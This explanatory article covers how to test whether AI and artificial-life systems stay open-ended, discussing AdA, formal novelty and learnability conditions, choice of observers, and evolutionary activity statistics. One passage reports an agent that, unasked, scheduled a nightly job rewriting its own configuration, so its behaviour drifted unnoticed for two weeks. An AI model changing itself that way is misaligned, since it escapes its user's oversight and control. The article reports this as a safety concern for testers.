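# Measuring whether an AI system's capabilities keep growing or level off

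## What it would mean for an AI system to keep improving without limit

Researchers call a system open-ended if it has no built-in end and keeps producing novel things of some stated kind, such as organisms, programs, game strategies or scientific results. When people call an AI system open-ended, they usually also mean that it keeps getting better. A well-documented case is AdA (Adaptive Agent), which the AI company DeepMind presented in 2023. AdA kept gaining skills over weeks of training, and then the gains began to shrink.

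The agent AdA acts in a simulated three-dimensional world, which it sees through a first-person camera, and it picks up and combines coloured objects. Each task pairs a world (terrain, objects and starting positions) with a game (a goal and some rules). One rule might be that when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both vanish and new objects appear. The agent often cannot see the rules and has to discover them by trial and error. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games into a training pool of 25 billion tasks. The environment allows more than 10^40 tasks. An automatic curriculum kept an archive of the 1,000 tasks on which the agent's predictions of its own reward were furthest off, and trained the agent on those. The archived tasks grew harder as the agent improved, though nobody had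 programmed the curriculum to make them harder.

Training took five weeks on 64 of Google's TPU chips, one week for a smaller teacher agent and four for AdA. Bauer and colleagues reported that AdA had still not converged at the end, but that gains had slowed in all of their related runs with networks of different sizes. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, interpreted the AdA results as the start of a plateau. They argued that novelty began to level off after about a month because the richness of the task space and the size of the network were limited, and that with ten times more compute AdA would almost certainly have stopped counting as open-ended. Three of AdA's core contributors also co-wrote this later paper.

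The two accounts are compatible, since a curve can keep rising as it flattens. The claim about ten times more compute is a forecast from a slowing curve, but some evidence supports the diagnosis behind it. Agents trained on the pool of 25 billion tasks scored higher on unseen tasks than agents of the same size trained on 200 million, and the gap was wider for the larger network.

### Where the question comes from

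The question is older than systems like AdA and comes from artificial life, a field whose researchers build programs that behave like living things. They wanted programs that, like biological evolution, never stop producing new forms. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024) traces the phrase "open-ended evolution" back to at least 1991. In Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built in the early 1990s, small programs copy themselves with errors and compete for processor time and memory. Ray wrote no score for them to maximise; they only have to survive. Even so, Tierra eventually stops producing anything new, as other digital evolution systems do.

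Biologists mostly expect the biosphere to remain inventive. Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019), in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, give the usual reason: evolution has been inventive for about four billion years, and as far as anyone knows the same mechanisms are at work today. They also report that an earlier workshop at York concluded that there is no simple single test for open-endedness. The York participants distinguished the ongoing generation of adaptive novelty from the ongoing growth of complexity, and subdivided both. Packard and colleagues regrouped the list into four categories, but acknowledged that they had not agreed among themselves on the best grouping. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) reports that there is still no full consensus on a definition.

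### Novelty, complexity and capability

Claims about AI add a criterion of their own to the two from York. Someone who calls a system open-ended may have any of these in mind:

- Sustained novelty. Later artifacts (an artifact is one item that the system produces and the test counts) keep differing from earlier ones in ways that an observer of the earlier ones could not predict.
- Growing complexity. Later artifacts have more structure, under a measure that separates structure from noise.
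- Growing capability. The system succeeds at more tasks, or harder ones, at a stated success rate and budget.

Hughes and colleagues' formal definition requires the artifacts to be novel. It also requires them to be learnable, which excludes pure noise.

Novelty alone is easy to produce. Packard and colleagues describe a very simple system by Arend Hintze that makes new entities indefinitely. The entities all differ, but they are statistically much the same, and the result is not comparable to a biosphere.

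It is less clear whether continued novelty requires growing complexity. Simple forms soon run out, which suggests that it does, as Russell Standish notes in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*. But the number of possible forms probably rises exponentially with complexity, so past a modest level, complexity could stop growing and new forms could still keep appearing for longer than anyone could observe. For example, there are 1,024 strings of 10 bits but about 1.3 × 10^30 strings of 100 bits, and a machine printing a billion of the longer strings every second would need about 40 trillion years to print them all. Standish cautions that nobody has proved that the number of forms rises exponentially.

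A little experimental evidence also comes from *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and Ofria, 2024). The team evolved digital cells that can form multicellular groups, over 101 three-hour runs. To track novelty, complexity and adaptation, they described ten distinct body forms, counted the program instructions that mattered for fitness, and had each stage compete against the one before it. The three were only loosely related and sometimes diverged. The team studied just one population, picked from 40 for its unusual shape, so the result doesn't establish how often they diverge.

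Measures of novelty and complexity can keep rising without the system becoming more broadly capable. In *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022) imagine a process that gives an agent an endless range of mazes and steadily enlarges its memory buffer. Novelty keeps rising because every maze is new, and so does a crude measure of complexity such as memory size, but the agent can still only solve mazes. Counting the tasks on which the agent has improved does not reveal this, because the agent may struggle with each new maze before solving it, which adds one to the count every time.

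Jiang and colleagues define generality relative to a fixed set of tasks and a passing threshold, which makes it clearer what the maze agent lacks. Model A is more general than model B if A passes more of the tasks and at least matches B on every task that B passes. Suppose the set holds 100 tasks that people do, five of them mazes. The maze agent's passes rise from zero to five and stay there, however many thousand more mazes it solves. If the set were instead 100 mazes of increasing size, the same agent's passes would keep rising for much longer. A claim that a system's capability is growing is therefore incomplete without a description of the task set.

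Real systems can partly resemble the maze agent. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, as open-ended. As it trains, it keeps finding strategies that beat human players, including players who have studied its earlier strategies. AlphaGo gains real skill this way, but only at Go.

### Finite and infinite open-endedness

The claim that an AI system keeps improving can cover only the period observed or all time. Hughes and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended, with horizon τ, if it meets their definition of open-endedness at all times before τ. They call it infinitely open-ended if it meets the definition no matter how large τ is. They classify AdA as finitely open-ended, with a horizon of about one month.

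Any test covers a finite period, so it can support the claim that a measure was still growing when the test ended, but it cannot prove that the growth will never end. A longer test has the same limit, because growth could stop the month after the test ends. A flat month is also weak evidence that growth has stopped for good, because growth can resume.

A tester needs an argument about how the system works to draw conclusions beyond the record. One exists for POET, a program that evolves terrains together with agents that learn to cross them. A fixed set of parameters describes every terrain POET can make, so Hughes and colleagues conclude that it must level off once its agents can cross them all. The case that biological evolution is open-ended also depends on how the system works, because it combines a very long record with a reason to think that the mechanism has not changed. *Characterizing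 Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* claims only that biological evolution appears "effectively open-ended" on geological timescales.

An AI model of fixed size seems unable to keep improving forever, because it has only finitely many possible versions. AdA, for example, has 353 million parameters. At 32 bits each, they allow at most 2 to the power of 11.3 billion different agents, so a series of new agents must eventually end. But this bound is too large to matter in practice, and AdA slowed down within weeks for much more ordinary reasons. It is more useful to ask how long a system can keep improving and what determines that length of time.

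### Systems that do part of their own optimising

Some of the systems that people most want to test contain a learned optimiser, which is a trained system that itself searches or learns. Learned parameters do part of the optimising, and a hand-written rule does the rest.

A trained update rule is the most literal example. In ordinary training, a formula written by a person changes a network's parameters, θ: new θ = θ − ηg, where g is the gradient (the direction in which the error rises fastest) and η is a small constant. A trained update rule replaces −ηg with the output of a second network, f: new θ = θ + f(g). Researchers train f beforehand, on many practice problems, to bring other networks to a low error quickly.

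A model can also learn within its context, from what it has seen since the session began, while its parameters stay fixed. During training, AdA gets several trials in a row at the same task and keeps its memory between them, which rewards exploring early and using the findings later. Extra trials raised its score on more than 80 per cent of 1,000 tasks kept out of training, with no change to the network. But agents trained with at most six trials per task stopped improving after 13 trials. When Bauer and colleagues raised the maximum to 24 and lengthened the memory to match, the agents could adapt over more than half an hour of play. AdA thus has one growth curve over weeks of training and another over minutes of play, and anyone who reports a plateau has to state which curve it is on.

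The remaining example is a language-model agent that rewrites its own tools. Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays the game Minecraft, uses a language model to propose tasks and to write and revise programs that carry them out. It stores the programs that work in a library for later programs to reuse, and Hughes and colleagues point out that it improves without any update to the model's parameters. *Position* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the safety of open-ended agents, describes add-ons for the agent software OpenClaw that also let an agent change its own configuration, prompts and memory without asking the user. In one reported incident, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and people took two weeks to notice that its behaviour had drifted. Tests run at the start and end of those two weeks would have measured two different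 systems, even if the underlying model was the same.

### Where the system ends

Whether an AI system is still improving depends on what the tester counts as part of the system. Hughes and colleagues argue that a language model alone, with fixed parameters, is not open-ended, because it learned from a fixed dataset and an observer who has also learned that dataset will eventually find nothing new in its output. No person could be that observer, and Hughes and colleagues grant that the model may look open-ended to people who explore a broad enough domain. They also grant that the argument is weaker when new material can enter through the model's context.

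If the system is defined to include the internet, it constantly receives new material. Jiang and colleagues suggest the internet as a domain for open-ended learning because it is open-ended. But a gain may then come from what people have added to the web. Suppose a model with fixed parameters and a search tool answers 40 of 100 questions correctly in January and 55 in June. If it still answers only 40 in June when the tester restricts it to a copy of the web from January, the whole gain came from changes to the web.

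The widest of these boundaries includes a laboratory and its staff, who retrain models on new data, some of it from the models' conversations with users, and who buy chips, fix faults and replace old models with new ones. The dataset is no longer fixed, so the argument against the model alone does not apply. Most long-run charts of AI progress describe one or more of these larger systems. A rising trend across a laboratory's successive models is not evidence that any one of them improves itself, and a flat score from one frozen model is not evidence against the trend.

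### The order of the procedure

A test of open-endedness involves several choices, and a tester who makes them in the wrong order can end up choosing the answer.

1. Choose what to count. This covers the boundary of the system, the artifacts, the observer and, for capability, the task set. For AdA, Hughes and colleagues took saved copies of the agent from successive points in training, with a human as observer.
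2. Measure at regular intervals, and record the time, compute and data spent up to each measurement.
3. Choose the scale before looking at the curve. When Bauer and colleagues plotted score against network size, they used an axis on which the step from 90 to 99 per cent is as long as the step from 99 to 99.9. On an ordinary axis the later step would almost disappear.
4. Read the curve, and ask whether the record is long enough to tell a plateau from slower growth. AdA's five weeks left room for both readings.
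5. Check for known failures, such as held-out tasks that leaked into training, a measure with a ceiling, noise that passed for novelty, or a learned optimiser that changed between two measurements.

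## Deciding what to count and who judges it new

A system's result on a test of open-endedness can depend on which of its products the tester counts and who judges whether they are new. With POET, for example, a tester could count the terrains, the agents that cross them, or the terrain-agent pairs. Hughes and colleagues count the pairs and argue that a human observer would find them surprising and understandable. Random mutations keep producing unexpected terrains, but each mutation is small, so a terrain's ancestors are a good guide to its features.

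Their formal definition turns these two properties into conditions called novelty and learnability. Sheth and colleagues adopted the definition in 2026, changing little beyond the notation.

### The definition

A system S produces a sequence of artifacts X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on. An observer O builds a statistical model from the first t artifacts that can predict any later artifact X_T. The loss ℓ(t,T) is the error of that prediction. E[ ] is the average over chance, which a tester could estimate by running identical copies of the system. The sign ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is".

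Novelty: ∀t, ∀T > t, ∃T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t,T′)] > E[ℓ(t,T)]

The condition means that if the observer stops learning at any time t, then for every later artifact there is a still later one that the observer predicts even worse. Easy artifacts may come in between, and the condition sets no limit on the wait for the next harder one.

Learnability: ∀T, ∀t < T, ∀t′ with t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′,T)] < E[ℓ(t,T)]

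Each additional artifact an observer sees must improve the observer's prediction of any given later artifact.

Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a research student reading another laboratory's papers. A student who knows only Newtonian mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but reading the earlier papers makes the later ones easier to predict. The student ignores the font, and the loss captures this by determining which features of an artifact matter, so the definition needs no separate term for "interesting". The tester must fix the loss in advance, without knowledge of the system. Otherwise an observer could discard the system's artifacts and judge a sequence of its own invention.

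### Televisions, Go and Wikipedia

A television that shows uniform random noise fails the novelty condition because its later pictures, though unpredictable, are no harder to predict than its earlier ones. Suppose it has 1,024 possible pictures, all equally likely, and the loss is the observer's surprise in bits. Once the observer has learned that the pictures are equally likely, the expected loss is 10 bits for both the next picture and the millionth.

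Now suppose someone keeps switching the television to a new, randomly chosen distribution of pictures. Each switch can surprise the observer, but the earlier channels carry no information about the next one. A longer history therefore does not lower the loss, so this television fails the learnability condition.

AlphaGo passes both tests when the observer is a human expert. The artifacts are the successive policies (rules for choosing moves) that it produces in training. These policies make winning moves that professionals would rarely play, and people who study AlphaGo's games do better against it. Hughes and colleagues then replace the expert with an oracle that knows perfect play, and AlphaGo with its successor AlphaZero. The oracle models how often each AlphaZero policy wins against perfect play, and none of the policies is ever novel to it. That result depends on both the loss and what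 the oracle knows. If the oracle had to predict the individual moves of a half-trained policy, it might do badly, because knowing perfect play doesn't help much in predicting a weak player's mistakes.

An average player finds AlphaZero novel earlier in training than an expert does, but eventually can no longer improve by studying it. AlphaZero is then no longer open-ended for that player. A system can pass the test without having explored its whole domain. Other researchers have found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero and are simple enough for amateurs to learn.

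A person who reads ever more complex articles from a fixed copy of Wikipedia meets a different limit. At first the articles are both novel and learnable. Once the reader's memory is full, each new article pushes out an old one. A reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with the chain rule, so a longer reading history no longer helps and the articles stop being learnable. In a narrow field such as elliptic curve cryptography, the reader could understand every article before running out of memory, and the articles would then stop being novel.

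The argument that a model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended also relies on the noisy television example. The model learned the distribution of its training data, so an observer could learn it too. The observer would then be uncertain only about random variation in the output, which averaging removes.

Hughes and colleagues make exceptions for retraining on new data and for context, and the exception for context is broad. In principle, a model could keep recombining ideas in its context if some external check showed which combinations were valid. Their argument holds for a frozen model that answers each prompt afresh, because its outputs are separate samples from an unchanging distribution. An agent that reads its earlier results before producing the next one, and runs programs to check them, does not produce samples of that kind, so the argument does not settle whether most agents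 are open-ended. Sheth and colleagues accordingly place models with added memory on a continuum between static models and fully open-ended agents.

### A gap in the definition

Both conditions compare one loss with another, and neither sets a minimum size for the difference. An invented loss, which does not come from Hughes and colleagues, shows why this matters:

ℓ(t,T) = 1 − 1/(T − t + 1)

For an observer who has seen no artifacts (t = 0), the loss is 0.50 on artifact 1, 0.91 on artifact 10 and 0.99 on artifact 100. It rises with each later artifact, so the system is novel. The loss on artifact 10 falls to 0.83 once the observer has seen five artifacts and to 0.50 after nine, so the system is also learnable. But the loss never reaches 1, and all the artifacts after the hundredth together add less than 0.01 to it. The definition therefore includes systems whose measured novelty levels off.

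A curve of this kind can flatten even when the system is not slowing down. If the loss is the share of an artifact's features that the observer gets wrong, it cannot exceed 1, and the curve flattens because the frozen observer is already wrong about nearly everything. An observer who keeps learning would see no slowdown in this example, because the loss on the next artifact is 0.50 every time.

In other cases the system really is levelling off and still passes. In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) give an earlier and broader definition. They call a process open-ended for a given observer if, after any moment, it will eventually produce another token (their word for an artifact) that the observer counts as new. Such a process must produce infinitely many distinct tokens. They point out that trivial processes qualify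 if the observer is undemanding. One is counting upwards for ever. Another is a machine that sets itself higher and higher speeds, which approach its top speed without reaching it.

Suppose the machine's targets are 50, 75 and 87.5 per cent of its top speed, and so on, each halving the remaining gap. A naive observer always predicts that later targets will equal the last one seen, and the loss is the error in percentage points. If this observer stops learning after the first target, the error is 25 points on the second target, 37.5 on the third and just under 50 on the tenth. If it stops after the ninth, the error on the tenth is about 0.1 points. For this observer, the machine meets both of Hughes and colleagues' conditions, although it has practically stopped changing. An observer who notices the halving predicts every target exactly and finds nothing new.

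A tester can close the gap by using a loss with no upper limit and deciding in advance how much it must rise to set a new record. For example, if each record must exceed the previous one by at least one bit, new records can continue forever only if the loss grows without limit.

Sigaud and colleagues suggest other ways to exclude trivial cases. An observer could insist that tokens be substantially new, or the system could be required to invent new kinds of goals as well as new goals of the same kind. The main limitation they name is that their definition does not require an agent to get better at anything. Novelty and learnability do not require this either.

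A definition can also avoid mentioning an observer. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* calls a system open-ended if it can continually generate novel structures or behaviours without settling into a fixed state or a cycle. A computer can check for fixed states and cycles without anyone's opinion. But a counter that runs upwards forever never repeats, so whether it is open-ended still depends on whether each new number counts as novel.

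### A probabilistic version and a version by compression

Strict learnability is hard to satisfy, because a single artifact that makes later ones no easier to predict is enough to break it. Hughes and colleagues therefore offer a version that they describe as weaker and more practical:

∀T, ∀t < T, ∀t′ with t < t′ < T, P(ℓ(t′,T) ≥ ℓ(t,T)) < δ

P is a probability and δ is a small number that the tester chooses. With δ = 0.05, a longer history must improve the prediction in more than 95 runs out of 100.

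This version can be harder to satisfy, because it applies to the loss in individual runs, where chance can hide a small improvement. Suppose one more artifact lowers the expected loss from 0.500 to 0.499, and the difference between the two losses has a standard deviation of 0.01 across runs. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the longer history fails to help in about 46 per cent of runs, so the system meets the original condition but fails the probabilistic one. If a hundred more artifacts lower the expected loss to 0.470, the longer history fails to help in about 0.1 per cent of runs. A sensible δ would therefore be larger when t and t′ are close together, and Hughes and colleagues suggest that δ could depend on t, t′ and T. They propose a matching change to novelty, under which the loss should be unlikely to fall as T grows. This is stricter in one respect, because the original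 condition allows any number of easy artifacts between the records.

The compression version replaces prediction error with description length. An observer who has seen t artifacts encodes artifact T as a binary string. The system is novel if, for any fixed history, some later artifact always needs a longer string, and learnable if a longer history always shortens the string. Prediction and compression are closely related because an efficient code uses about 3 bits for an outcome to which the observer gave a probability of 1/8, and 10 bits for one with a probability of 1/1,024.

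Hughes and colleagues conjecture that the two versions are equivalent under appropriate conditions. Those conditions would have to deal with the gap described above, because the compression version doesn't have it. A string has a whole number of bits, so each increase in description length is at least one bit, and the length has to grow without limit. Learnability also becomes very demanding. If each additional artifact in the history saves at least one bit, the thousandth artifact's description must be at least 998 bits long for an observer who has seen only the first. If a tester averages the lengths over many runs, fractions of a bit become possible and the gap returns.

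The observer may also use a lossy code, which reproduces the artifact only to within a permitted error ε. This helps to exclude trivial novelty. In the example of the speeding machine, every target from the seventh onwards lies within one percentage point of the top speed. If ε is one point, a single short string can stand for all of them, so no target after the seventh counts as new. Because the result depends on ε, Hughes and colleagues suggest plotting the length of the shortest possible description against the permitted error and comparing whole curves. They leave open whether one curve has to lie above another everywhere or only on average.

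### The objection that no fixed detector is enough

Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham, two researchers in artificial life, think trying to quantify open-endedness is misguided. Any measure depends on a model of how the system behaves. A truly open-ended system will eventually do something outside that model, and the measure won't capture it. They would rather study the mechanisms that make a system open-ended.

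*Defining and simulating open-ended novelty* (Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues, 2016) proposes a classification of novelty, which Stepney and Beslon (2016) summarise in *Open-Endedness*. An observer's model lists the types of thing in the system, their variables and their relations. A meta-model supplies the concepts for building such models. If an observer records the leg length and weight of simulated animals, longer legs are a variation, because the model already has a variable for leg length. Wings are an innovation, because the observer has to add them to the model. If the animals merge into colonies that reproduce as units, the observer needs the concept of a further level of organisation, which changes the meta-model. Stepney and Beslon call this emergence. They count a system as open-ended only if it keeps producing innovations or emergence. *Towards origins of virtual artificial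 life* explains that this is a high bar, because an innovation enlarges the space of possibilities, but exploring the enlarged space is again only variation.

A detector with columns only for leg length and weight would miss the wings. A programmer can add a column for wings, but only after seeing or anticipating them. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a fixed rule, shows the same problem. Its code refers only to cells, but people who watch it also describe gliders, which are patterns that travel across the grid. Someone who knows about gliders can easily write a program to recognise them. Stepney and Beslon considered it an open research question how a simulator could recognise unanticipated patterns by itself.

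Biologists have met a similar problem. *Computability, Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and an inherent limit*, a 2011 paper on the predictability of evolution, observes that many models of evolution consider only a small, predefined set of genotypes. These models can predict well in the short term but fail once evolution produces a genotype outside the set. In *Modelling and measuring open-endedness*, Stepney (2021) extends this concern to the concept of open-endedness, which she expands by applying a model of the concept to the concept itself.

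Stepney and Hickinbotham studied Stringmol, a simulated chemistry in which the molecules are small programs, and in which parasites and their hosts drove each other to evolve new attacks and defences. Channon, Bedau and colleagues (2024) report in *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* that the pair started with general measures, mainly one of evolutionary activity beyond what chance produces, and then developed measures for the particular innovations in Stringmol. The pair concluded that any study of open-endedness will need both kinds.

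### How far the reply goes

Hughes and colleagues reply that the claim becomes objective and measurable once someone specifies the observer. If the observer is human, for instance, an experiment can measure how well people predict the system. They add that all reasonable observers might eventually agree, but leave the question open. They propose, as a reasonable observer, one whose predictions come to approximate Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. No computer can carry out this method exactly.

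The reply works against the charge that open-endedness is a matter of taste, because two testers with the same observer, loss and artifacts should get the same result. The reply is weaker against Stepney and Hickinbotham's argument that any fixed measure goes out of date. The observer's model may learn, but the loss has to stay fixed from the start. The loss determines which features count, so an observer who learns from leg lengths and weights will never discover wings.

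How serious this objection is depends on what the observer receives. Software systems can save every artifact in full. A predictor that sees the whole grid of the Game of Life can learn that gliders keep moving without being told about gliders. If the record is complete and the loss covers all of it, the objection becomes one about the observer's ability. A new kind of artifact then raises the loss, and if the observer is too weak to learn it, the system appears to fail on learnability. If the record omits the relevant features, the system appears to have reached a plateau. Both results would be wrong, and a tester could not tell from the scores alone.

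Even with a fixed observer, no finite record can meet the novelty condition as written, because some artifact in it has the highest loss and no later one exceeds it. Sigaud and colleagues admit that their own definition has the same difficulty. A tester can only check whether artifacts were still reaching new highs in loss near the end of the record.

The two positions are therefore easier to combine in practice than in theory. A tester can fix one or more observers before the run and report their results unchanged. If something appears that none of them can detect, the tester can design a new observer and apply it to all the saved artifacts, starting with the earliest. Switching observers partway through a single curve would be a mistake, because the new observer could cause a jump.

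### Human raters, language models and trained predictors

Hughes and colleagues name three practical ways to judge novelty and learnability but do not test them. A system can also act as its own observer, as AlphaGo does when it plays against itself and learns from the surprises. An observer whose feedback improves the system is unsuitable as the judge of novelty, because the system may learn to satisfy it without producing anything others would find new.

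Human raters are worth using because most developers want artifacts that are new and useful to people, and Hughes and colleagues treat humans as the most important class of observer. Their judgements could be collected as on Picbreeder, a website where visitors breed pictures by choosing the ones they like. But people are slow and expensive, and they tire and forget. They also can't unlearn an artifact, so a tester needs separate groups to compare short and long histories. For example, one group could see 10 artifacts and another 100 before both predict artifact 200.

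A language model can serve as the judge. Language models have learned from human writing what people tend to find interesting, and they can rate thousands of artifacts. A tester can also return the model to the same starting state and vary only the history in its context. But a model trained on the domain is partly in the position of the oracle in Go, and may find little new. The tester also has to use the same version of the judge for the whole record, and a judge related to the system under test may share its blind spots.

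**A predictor trained online.** This observer is a statistical model that starts with little or no knowledge of the domain and updates after every artifact. The method that Hughes and colleagues mention, Follow-the-Regularized-Leader, chooses at each step the parameters w that minimise

(total loss of w on all artifacts so far) + R(w)

where R(w) is a penalty that discourages extreme values. It fits the definition most directly. The tester saves copies of the predictor after 10, 100 and 1,000 artifacts, runs each copy on artifacts 1,001 to 2,000, and obtains ℓ(t,T) for every combination. Anyone with the data can repeat the calculation.

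A trained predictor may be too simple for the artifacts, or noise may look like novelty when there are too few runs to average. Hughes and colleagues suggest subtracting an estimate of the unavoidable noise from the loss. A tester can also try the predictor on sequences with known answers before using it on the system. This trial should show no novelty in the noisy television and no learnability in the one that someone switches at random. If it shows either, the tester needs a different predictor or more runs.

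## Testing whether new things keep appearing and last

An artifact can surprise every observer and vanish a moment later, so researchers in artificial life measure how long new things last as well as how often they appear. Their best-known method, evolutionary activity statistics, goes back to a 1992 paper by Mark Bedau and Norman Packard. It requires only a record of which things existed when, not a trained observer. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* lists it as one of the two main suites of metrics for open-ended evolution.

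### A counter for every component

The tester first decides what the system's components are. They might be genes, genotypes (complete sets of genes) or families of species. Each component gets a counter that goes up by one at every time step in which the component exists. The reasoning is that harmful innovations soon disappear, so one that stays has probably been useful. In the version that Bedau, Snyder and colleagues (1997) gave in *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems*, the counter reads zero once the component has died out:

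aᵢ(t) = the number of steps up to t in which component i has existed, if it still exists at t; otherwise 0

Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, computed these statistics from the counters:

- Diversity: D(t) = the number of components with aᵢ(t) > 0
- Total activity: A(t) = the sum of all aᵢ(t)
- Mean activity: A(t) / D(t)
- New activity: the sum of those aᵢ(t) that lie between a₀ and a₁, divided by D(t)

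The limits a₀ and a₁ set a narrow age range. Components younger than a₀ may have survived by luck, and those older than a₁ are no longer new.

Suppose a record covers five steps. Component A exists in all five, B exists in steps 2 and 3, and C exists in steps 3 to 5. The window includes only a counter value of 3.

| Step | A | B | C | Diversity | Total activity | Mean activity | New activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
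| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 4.0 | 1.5 |

New activity appears when A reaches age 3 and again when C does. B dies before that age, so it adds none. At step 4, the mean rises from 2 to 3 although the total stays at 6, because B's death removes a young component from the average. A rising mean can therefore come from deaths as well as from lasting success.

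### The neutral shadow

Counters rise even where nothing adapts, because some components survive by luck. To find out how much luck contributes, Bedau and colleagues ran each computer model alongside a neutral shadow, a control run with selection switched off. When an organism is born in the real run, a randomly chosen shadow organism reproduces, and when one dies, a randomly chosen shadow organism dies. The mutation rate is the same in both runs, but a genotype in the shadow can last only by luck.

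The tester also uses the shadow run to set the window for new activity. The tester pools the counter readings from each run and plots the share at each value. The real run has relatively more high readings because selection preserves well-adapted genotypes. The two curves cross at some value a′, and the window extends on either side of a′ by 5 per cent of the distance from a′ to the highest reading. In one run, the curves crossed at 210,000 and the window ran from 170,000 to 250,000. This standard is lenient because a reading at the crossing is just as common in the shadow run as in the real one.

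Finally, the tester subtracts the shadow's new and mean activity from those of the real run, and treats a negligible or negative remainder as zero. The long-term trends then place the system in one of three classes:

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no adaptive activity | bounded | zero | zero |
| 2: bounded activity | bounded | positive | bounded |
| 3: unbounded activity | unbounded | positive | bounded |

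In class 3, total activity grows because diversity grows. "Positive" means that the average over all time stays above zero. "Unbounded" is stricter than in ordinary use and means that the highest value so far, divided by the time elapsed, approaches a limit above zero. Diversity that grew as the square root of time would therefore count as bounded, even though it would eventually pass any ceiling. It would reach 1,000 components after a million steps and 10,000 after 100 million, but the ratio of diversity to time would fall from 0.001 to 0.0001.

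### Echo and the fossil record

Bedau and colleagues applied the test to Echo, a model by the computer scientist John Holland. Echo's agents carry strings of letters that determine which other agents they fight, trade with and mate with, and they reproduce when they have collected enough resources. The team varied the mutation rate, the chance that agents interact and a tax on resources across the whole range of values at which Echo can run.

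When mutation was almost absent, one genotype lasted indefinitely and its counter rose by one at every step. The same happened in the shadow, so subtracting the shadow's count left nothing. When mutation was almost certain, nearly every child had a new genotype. Diversity was very high, but no genotype could spread. The shadow again looked the same, so both settings belong to class 1. At moderate mutation rates, with frequent interaction and a substantial tax, new and mean activity clearly exceeded the shadow's, which put Echo in class 2. It never reached class 3 because its diversity stayed bounded.

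For comparison, Bedau and colleagues used two fossil databases spanning more than 500 million years. One covers 7,111 families from all kingdoms, and the other covers 3,358 families of marine animals. Despite mass extinctions, diversity rose over the whole period, new activity stayed positive and mean activity was bounded. They therefore placed the biosphere in class 3, and they suspected that no artificial system belonged there.

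The evidence about Echo is stronger than the evidence about the biosphere. The fossil record has no shadow run, so Bedau and colleagues assumed that any family that left fossils had been well adapted. Palaeontologists also have more fossils from recent periods than from older ones, which can make diversity, the statistic that separates class 3 from class 2, seem to rise. Bedau and colleagues acknowledged this bias and left a more rigorous check to later work.

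### Toy models that seem to pass

In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* (1999), Maley tried to reach class 3 with very simple models. In each model, species represented by 32-bit strings spread from the centre of a grid with 65,536 places. Maley stopped the runs before the grid filled up, reasoning that every system has some ceiling and that life on Earth is still far below its own.

In Urmodel 1, species spread into empty places and mutate each time they do. Diversity rose steadily, but the model's counters looked identical to the shadow's. In Urmodel 3, the species are parasites, and each place holds an unchanging host. A parasite can displace its neighbour if it matches the neighbour's host at least as well as the neighbour does. Diversity, mean activity and new activity all rose. In Urmodel 4, the hosts evolve too. Diversity rose and new activity stayed above the shadow's, but mean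 activity levelled off.

Maley classified both Urmodel 3 and Urmodel 4 as having unbounded activity, but added that nobody would be satisfied with Urmodel 3 as an open-ended system. Its products never surprise anyone, and the programmer supplies the niches (ways of surviving) that species in nature create for one another.

Alastair Channon, who later tested a system of his own, rejected the claim that Urmodel 3 and Urmodel 4 pass the test. Urmodel 3 shows less new activity than its shadow, and Maley had assumed that the two curves would cross if the run continued. Urmodel 4 has lower mean activity than its shadow. Under the subtraction rule, both shortfalls count as zero, so Channon is right.

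However, the shortfall in Urmodel 4 also reveals a fault in the counters. A successful parasite puts pressure on the hosts to evolve a defence, which soon makes the parasite obsolete. Strong selection can thus give components shorter lives than luck would, and a test based on age then mistakes rapid adaptation for none. Maley proposed counting the components that are already numerous while still young:

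New activity = the number of components with pᵢ(t) > p₀ and aᵢ(t) < k₀

Here pᵢ(t) is the number of copies of component i, and the tester sets the thresholds p₀ and k₀ by comparison with a shadow.

A later measure, non-neutral activity, also gives higher scores when components spread. In the version in *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025), the tester samples each component's share of the population at intervals, squares each increase and adds up the squares. A component whose share stays level adds nothing to the score. *Flow-Lenia* (2025), a study of a simulated world of moving patterns, uses the measure for this reason, alongside one based on the amount of each component.

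The score depends on the sampling interval. A rise from 10 to 50 per cent within one interval adds 0.4² = 0.16, but the same rise spread evenly over four intervals adds only 4 × 0.1² = 0.04. The score would also keep rising forever if two old components took turns dominating the population, so a rising score alone doesn't show that anything new has appeared.

### Geb, and a stricter test

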